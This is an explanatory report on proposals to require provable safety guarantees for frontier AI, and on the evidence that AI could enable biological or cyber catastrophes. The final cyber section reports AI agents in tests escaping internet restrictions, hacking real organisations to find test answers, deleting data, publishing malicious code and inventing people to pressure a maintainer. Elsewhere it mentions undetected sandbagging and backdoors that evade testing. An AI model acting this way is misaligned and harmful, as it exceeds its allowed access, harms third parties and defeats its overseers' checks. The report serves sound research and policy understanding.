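# Requiring provable safety guarantees before advanced AI is deployed

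## What a provable safety guarantee is and who wants it required

A provable safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system cannot violate a stated safety property, or that the probability of a violation does not exceed a specific limit. Either kind holds only under stated assumptions. Some researchers want governments to ban the use of the most advanced AI systems until their developers supply such a guarantee against catastrophes, such as the system helping someone start a pandemic or escaping human control.

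The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or chip meets a precise description of what it must or must not do. Chip designers were routinely using automated provers by 2000, according to *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest case for provable AI. Advocates and sceptics disagree about whether formal verification can work for general-purpose AI as it does for chips.

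### Frontier models and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that a training process adjusts automatically. Engineers don't write the rules such a model follows, which is a large part of why it is hard to prove anything about it.

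Lawmakers need a more precise boundary than "most capable". California adopted a definition in September 2025 that, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers models that have general output, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A count of operations is convenient for regulators, but it measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the model's capability.

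Deployment means putting a model to use. Often the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives customers access over the internet, so that it can monitor what they do and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer can also publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download and alter this "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall it. A company also deploys a model when it uses its own model internally, for instance to write code or do research. According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), California's law requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

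A proof that depends on the developer's filters and monitoring does not apply to a downloaded copy if someone has removed the filters. And a requirement that applies only at public release comes too late to prevent harm that begins inside the company before release.

### Tests, safety arguments and proofs

A small login program might ask for a name and an eight-character password, then grant or refuse access. It must never grant access to anyone who has not entered valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro use nearly the same rule to show that some specifications are easy to write. They also note that people keep finding embarrassing flaws in basic software of this kind.

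A tester checks a login program by trying some inputs, such as a wrong password, an empty one, and one that is far too long. A keyboard with 95 printable characters allows about 6.6 million billion eight-character passwords, and a machine trying a million every second would need about 210 years to test them all on one account. The tester can therefore try only a sample, which would almost certainly miss a master password that a dishonest programmer had hidden in the code.

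A proof is based on the program's code instead of samples of its behaviour. The engineer first states the rule for every possible input *x*: if the program grants access on *x*, then *x* contains valid credentials. She then shows that only one path through the program leads to the instruction that grants access, and that this path requires all eight characters of the typed password to match the stored one. So no input gets in without the right password, including the millions of billions that nobody tried. A hidden master password would create another path to the same instruction, and the proof would fail.

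Such proofs can be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker that is about 300 lines of code long. Easy checking is important to their plans because people who trust the checker do not have to trust whoever produced the proof, so even an AI system of doubtful loyalty could produce it.

Most safety engineering relies on something between a test and a proof, called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the access program might include an independent review of the code, ten thousand tests, an alarm that reports repeated failures, and a similar program's record of ten years without a break-in. It can include proofs, but it can also cover things that no proof about the code can, such as whether staff leave their passwords on notes stuck to their screens.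 But somebody has to judge how much weight to give all this evidence.

Neither tests nor proofs protect against a wrongly written rule. If the list of valid credentials still includes people who have left the company, a former employee can log in even though the program passes its tests and the proof is correct. The rule also omits a requirement its owner took for granted, that valid users must be let in, so a program that refuses everyone satisfies it.

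The weakness of testing has already shown up in frontier models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper adds that someone could plant a backdoor in a model and, as with the master password, testers would have no practical way of detecting it unless they knew the trigger. Unlike a password checker, a model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

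### Three demands that people confuse

The phrase "provably safe" can stand for demands of quite different strength, and the access program shows how far apart they lie.

One demand is for proof that a harm cannot occur. Suppose an engineer has proved that no one can access a system without valid credentials. The system's owner worries about intruders, and the proof does not rule them out, because an intruder could guess the password.

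A more modest demand is for a proved limit on the probability of the harm. Suppose the system draws each password at random, with every combination equally likely, and locks the account after five wrong attempts. An intruder who can only guess then has at most five chances in 6.6 million billion of getting in. That is a theorem, and for most purposes it is as good as a proof that the intruder can't get in. But it no longer describes the system if users choose their own passwords and half of them choose the name of a pet, because the theorem, though still true, assumes that passwords are random.

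The weakest demand is for a well-evidenced argument that the risk is low. Such an argument may well include a number, but the number is an estimate. For example, ten years without a break-in suggest that break-ins are rare, but one could still happen in the eleventh year.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept weaker assurances than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Their strongest form of guarantee is a formal proof that covers all inputs. They also allow a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning a bound that the true probability never exceeds. Where neither is available, they allow an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computing time, though it may still be wrong when somebody has to make a decision. They describe what they want as a safety case, provided that it yields quantified guarantees, and they let it draw on experiments as well as theory.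 The distinction between requiring a proof and requiring a very good argument is therefore less sharp in their paper than in the public debate.

Liu and Feng (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider proof across every possible scenario ideal in theory but impractical for systems such as robots and driverless cars, because dangerous situations are rare, complex and hard to enumerate. They recommend proving limits on the probability of failure instead. A law that required "provable safety" without defining it would leave developers to guess which of these standards they had to meet, and the answer might determine whether anyone could lawfully deploy a frontier model.

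### The proposal and its advocates

David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the idea and called it "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, and supplies a proof or a bound that others can check. A rule against harming people requires a world model, because whether a piece of advice or a design for a molecule harms anyone depends on what happens after it leaves the machine. The access program barely needs one, since its rule concerns only inputs and outputs. The proposal allows versions of each component that range from weak to very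 ambitious.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety, with evidence good enough to justify high confidence. They reason that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification, and some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. They do not fix the threshold, but they expect guarantees based on a world model to become increasingly important for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of autonomy.

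They cite bridges to show what theory can add to trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a fair argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers reached that figure with approximate models and generous safety margins, which do not prove that a bridge cannot fall.

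Tegmark and Omohundro had gone further a year earlier. In their subtitle, they call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work. In the text they write, a little more carefully, that it may be the only *guaranteed* solution. They begin from Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. On this view, passing evaluations is necessary but never sufficient.

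The logical case for the policy is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns whether a proof exists, while a regulator learns only whether the developer has found one. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the search for a proof as covering a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, so a safe system might go without one for a long time. The argument also assumes that the formally specified property is the one people care about, and that the formal description matches the real machine and its surroundings.

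Unlike present AI, the powerful systems they propose to deploy would generally not be neural networks. They expect neural networks to discover useful knowledge and algorithms, AI tools to turn these into conventional code with a proof attached, and secure hardware to run only that code.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI* on 9 December 2023, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this to the ban on selling a drug without figures for its side effects. Earlier in the talk, he had defined "provable" as meaning that the laws of physics rule the harm out, rather than in the weaker sense of persuading a judge. A quantitative bound allows some stated chance of harm, so his proposed law would accept less than proof that harm is physically impossible.

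According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Russell said in December 2025 that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation.

The most direct attempt to build the technology is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed until 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a statement of the programme's aims, his successor, Nora Ammann, writes that the programme originally set out to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with verified software for cybersecurity. The speed of AI progress had already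 changed the programme's plans in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published that year, Dalrymple wrote that the agency now saw little value in paying for specialised AI to do the proving, because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the skills anyway.

The programme would seek proofs about what an AI produces. It is often misread as trying to prove the AI itself safe, and Dalrymple corrected this in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He compared unsafe AI to uranium kept inside a containment vessel. Engineers would have the AI produce something useful, such as a piece of software, and release that product only once they had a proof about it. He still thinks this could work technically for narrow uses in which people can reliably audit the specification, and he estimates that tasks with a uniquely correct, checkable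 answer make up between 5 and 12% of GDP. But he no longer believes that the companies and governments in the AI race would agree to be bound by it.

Current legislative proposals have also moved towards testing. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published a model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. According to its summary, the bill would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The summary does not mention proof.

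### What the sceptics dispute

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes that anyone will soon obtain strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and our models of bodies, minds and societies are rough approximations. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verification tools can handle networks with billions of parameters. He also objects that if a guarantee relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model is right. He supports using formal verification alongside other safety methods, but objects to overclaiming what it can do.

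In the discussion beneath Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of his specific points but concluded that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind instead of having to verify existing ones. He wrote that his own aim is infrastructure that withstands attack by AI. The two men therefore disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Their hardest disagreement is over whether a guarantee can ever cover the open-ended behaviour of a general model.

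### The order of decisions

Whether it is reasonable to require a proof of safety depends on several questions, which an official should take in order. The first is how likely AI is to enable a catastrophe. The evidence differs for biological, cyber and nuclear harm, so each needs its own judgement. The next is how much risk society will tolerate, and whether ordinary tests could show that a model stays below that level. If they could, a proof would be an unnecessary expense. If they can't, someone must state exactly what must not happen and describe the world in which it could. The official can then ask what engineers can prove, first about the model itself and afterwards about the software and hardware around it. Where engineers can't provide a proof, the official has to decide what kind of safety case to accept instead. The last question is how to write all this into a law that a developer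 can obey and an inspector can enforce.

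## Judging the evidence that AI could enable a biological catastrophe

A deliberate epidemic could kill far more people than most other misuses of AI. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in his annual speech in October 2026 that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could "change the stakes". MI5 has also caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This shows that some people who plan violence use AI, but not that any of them has tried to make a biological weapon with it.

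Security services publish little about real attempts. Most public evidence comes instead from tests of AI models, experiments with volunteers and surveys of experts.

### From intent to release

To cause a biological catastrophe, an attacker must want to cause mass death, learn what to make and how, obtain materials and equipment, acquire the necessary laboratory skill, produce enough of a dangerous agent, and release it so that it spreads.

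AI could most obviously help an attacker by providing knowledge. A chat model can explain a scientific paper in plain language and answer follow-up questions. It can also advise on what to buy, but it can't supply the goods, and some companies that make DNA to order screen what customers request.

The dispute is over laboratory skill. Biology experiments often fail for obscure reasons, and a beginner without an experienced colleague may never find out why. Seth Donoughe, a biosecurity researcher, told TIME in July 2025 that experts had long seen troubleshooting these failures as a major obstacle for terrorist groups. He thought AI could give "many, many more people" access to the necessary expertise, according to Wish Pittsburgh's copy of the article.

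How much AI raises the risk depends heavily on which step it improves. An attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined attacker has a 50% chance of learning what to do, then a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, a 5% chance of mastering the laboratory work, and a 20% chance of producing and releasing the agent effectively. The attempt then has a one in 1,000 chance of success. An AI that supplied the knowledge perfectly would only double that chance, to one in 500. An AI that raised the chance of mastering the laboratory work from 5% to 50% would increase the overall chance tenfold, to one in 100. Either kind of help might also persuade more people to try.

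### Novices, experts and two kinds of AI

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. Uplift for novices worries people because there are so many of them and nearly all would fail without help. Experts are few, but they have already overcome several of the obstacles, so a smaller improvement might be enough for them to succeed.

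Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The known-weapons threshold applies if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use an existing type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The novel-weapons threshold applies if a model can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of such weapon.

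*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, distinguishes chat models from biological AI models, which can help scientists design new proteins and organisms. Chat models mostly give advice, while a biological AI model might help an expert create something that does not exist in nature. A novice would struggle to turn a biological AI model's output into anything real.

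This distinction is weakening, because chat models can now operate software themselves. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming, and in one experiment a model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On average, the rebuilt tools performed 82% as well as the originals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Restricting access to a specialised design tool achieves less if a general model can rebuild it.

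### What knowledge tests measure

The best-known test of AI in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory work on viruses, including how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists averaged only 22%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

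Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests that SecureBio gave it. One test covers facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know, and the model scored 68% on it.

These scores leave little doubt that models know a great deal of virology, but they are weaker evidence that models could enable an attack. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Scores also depend on which questions a tester includes. In the version the report describes, 172 of the 279 questions require images, so a text-only score covers only the other 107.

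A model that scores 58% gets 42% of the questions wrong. An expert may notice a mistake, but a beginner could spend weeks acting on it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from beginning to end, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

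### Experiments with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to give AI to some people and withhold it from others. In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each ran such an experiment, asking participants to work out on paper how an attack might proceed. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them with doctoral-level laboratory expertise, to work with or without GPT-4. Neither experiment found that AI gave participants a significant advantage over the internet alone. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because far more capable models have replaced the ones tested.

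Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

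But making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. The best evidence about that work comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

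Participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it completed them. The table compares this result and a secondary one with what people had expected.

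| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What the researchers had assumed when choosing the trial's size | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

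With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

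Other results favour AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, though this advantage was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions. No other task showed a significant difference. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 steps. They also used a statistical model combining all the tasks to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because they added it afterwards, when the planned one had so little data.

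### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

A written test measures how well a model answers an expert's questions, but it takes a laboratory trial to measure what a beginner can do with the answers. Beginners may not know what has gone wrong, so they can't describe the problem or recognise bad advice. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

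The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't correct. They often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use in one core task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some of the difficulty was probably in the manual work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching someone perform them. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

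Zhang and colleagues' study helps separate these explanations. Its participants were also novices, and they did very well with AI on computer-based tasks. Poor skill at using AI therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the weak laboratory result. But the comparison is imperfect, because Zhang's participants knew from the test questions what they had to find out, whereas people in the laboratory had to work that out for themselves.

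*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the idea because they had deliberately recruited people with hardly any experience.

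### What a null result on older models shows about current ones

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. Developers have released several generations since then. The result is a baseline for the models and participants tested, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

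Nobody can tell from rising test scores how much more a current model would help beginners, because that depends on why they fail. A model that knows more may change little if beginners fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, but one that makes fewer mistakes and prompts them for a photograph could change a lot if they fail mainly because they ask poor questions and get wrong answers.

The trial's conditions were also easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials at hand and never had to join the separate tasks into a complete project, so a real beginner would face more obstacles. But a real attacker might have much longer than eight weeks, more practice with AI, or an accomplice with scientific training.

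### What developers have concluded about their own models

Developers have tightened safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards.

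Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Fortune (2025) explains that "High" on OpenAI's scale means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this.

More capable models have not made the judgement easier. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the known-weapons threshold. The company treats the model as if it does, and considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. It concludes that the model does not cross the novel-weapons threshold.

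Anthropic relied partly on automated tests to assess the risk from known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. In a test about DNA order screening, the model met every criterion for only one target in ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in reality.

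Much of the evidence on novel weapons came from specialists, who developed attack scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found it very strong on logistics and the research literature, but it misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as known quantities, and rarely had new ideas. It therefore seems more useful for planning an attack than for producing a weapon. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

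Panels like these are small, and their members can disagree sharply. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a 0.

Anthropic also used a defensive exercise to study how much AI helps experts. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the exercise suggests that AI can help trained biologists work outside their own field, which the laboratory trial of novices could not have shown.

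When a model is capable enough to worry its developer, safety depends on whether it refuses dangerous requests. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to trick, with high refusal rates on adversarial prompts about biology and other dangerous subjects. OpenAI points out that the prompts were designed to defeat its older models, so the comparison favors the new one. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, so officials can take less reassurance from a low score on a dangerous skill.

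### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

None of these findings gives a probability of catastrophe. To estimate one, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those annual risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

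Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute survey did not expect AI to match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the institute published the survey.

The same experts might not put the annual risk at 1.5% now, even though a model has passed the test. Those who thought such a model was years away probably imagined one that was also much better at everything else, and they may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. The model that passed was one of those that gave beginners little help in the laboratory a few months later.

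Forecasts so far have erred in both directions, which is a reason for caution. Survey participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists on a written test, while the experts and forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's results expected far more success than anyone achieved.

In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the surveyed experts lowered their risk forecasts almost to the original baseline when they assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. Neither measure requires a mathematical proof. By the experts' estimates, conventional precautions could remove most of the added risk, provided that they work and that attackers cannot switch to an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards.

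### How sceptics and worried experts read the same data

A sceptic gives most weight to the laboratory trial, because it is the largest test of hands-on work and the people with AI did no better on its main measure than those without it. On this view, high scores on written tests are weak evidence that AI helps people do laboratory work, and the practical difficulty of biology still protects the public.

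Worried experts answer that the trial studied the wrong people and used models that are now out of date. A terrorist group could recruit a biology graduate, who would catch some of the errors that defeated the novices. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, though it still needed their judgement. The trial also could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so it offers limited reassurance when one success could kill a great many people.

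The worried experts are right that the trial sets no upper limit on what current models can do, but nobody has publicly shown a beginner completing the laboratory work because of AI, as the sceptics point out. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by repeating the trial with current models and including some participants with scientific training.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If novices' lack of laboratory skill were the only obstacle, the risk should rise fivefold. The smaller figure suggests that the forecasters expect other steps to remain difficult, or that they attribute much of the risk to people who already have laboratory skills.

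## Judging the evidence that AI could enable a cyber catastrophe

A good test score is stronger evidence of real danger in cybersecurity than in biology, because attacking a computer network doesn't require a laboratory and an AI model that can write and run code can do much of the work itself. There is also more evidence from real events. In 2026, AI models taking tests broke into the systems of several organisations that had no part in those tests. But none of the AI-run attacks made public so far has come close to a catastrophe.

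### What would make a cyberattack a catastrophe

Criminals and spies break into computers every day, and most victims recover. Whether an attack is a catastrophe depends on how much total damage it does, whether it harms people or machinery as well as data, how long it lasts, and whether the failure spreads to other systems. For example, a hospital can work on paper for an afternoon but not for a month, and a water company that loses electricity may soon fail too.

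NotPetya, one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, is a useful benchmark for judging what would count as a catastrophe. Hackers from Russian military intelligence released this malicious software in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world within hours and made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, as former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired in 2018. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Companies could rebuild because NotPetya destroyed data, not machinery. An attack of similar reach that also wrecked power stations would be far worse. California's 2025 law sets a lower threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

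The worst losses come when many systems fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers in any given week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in an average week, and a week in which 50 fail is practically impossible. Now suppose all 1,000 rely on the same product, which has a 1% chance of failing each week. The average is still ten, but about once every two years every hospital fails at once. AI that makes single break-ins easier raises the average number of failures. A catastrophe also requires something that links the failures, such as shared software or an attack that spreads by itself.

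AI could contribute to such an attack in three ways. People could direct an AI to carry it out. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts on computers over many steps, could attack systems that nobody told it to attack. Or AI could discover a weakness in a protection that much of the world uses. Filters that block dangerous requests help against malicious customers, but they do little to stop an agent whose developer is running it without them, or to prevent researchers from deliberately using AI to find such a weakness.

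### A spying campaign that AI mostly ran

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of people using AI to attack. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90% of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers breached only a small number of their targets (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

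Outside specialists questioned how much the AI had done. Some complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, a security consultant, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that did not work.

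The percentage measures how much of the labour the AI did, not how skilled it was. If AI does 80% of the work, the same people can attack five times as many targets, and at 90% ten times as many, provided their own share stays the same for each target. That is a serious gain for a spy agency even if the AI does nothing its staff couldn't do. But the attackers were after information, so the campaign is not evidence that AI can help anyone destroy things.

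### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. From 8 July, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026). A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

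The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had announced it by 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, 11 days after its models first got online, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

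Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, which found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. A set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The company later found a fourth case, from January, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

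The intrusions caused limited harm. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

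Anthropic first thought the models had sincerely believed the internet was part of the exercise, but later concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model mention possible harm more often, but it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

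Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience, although it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

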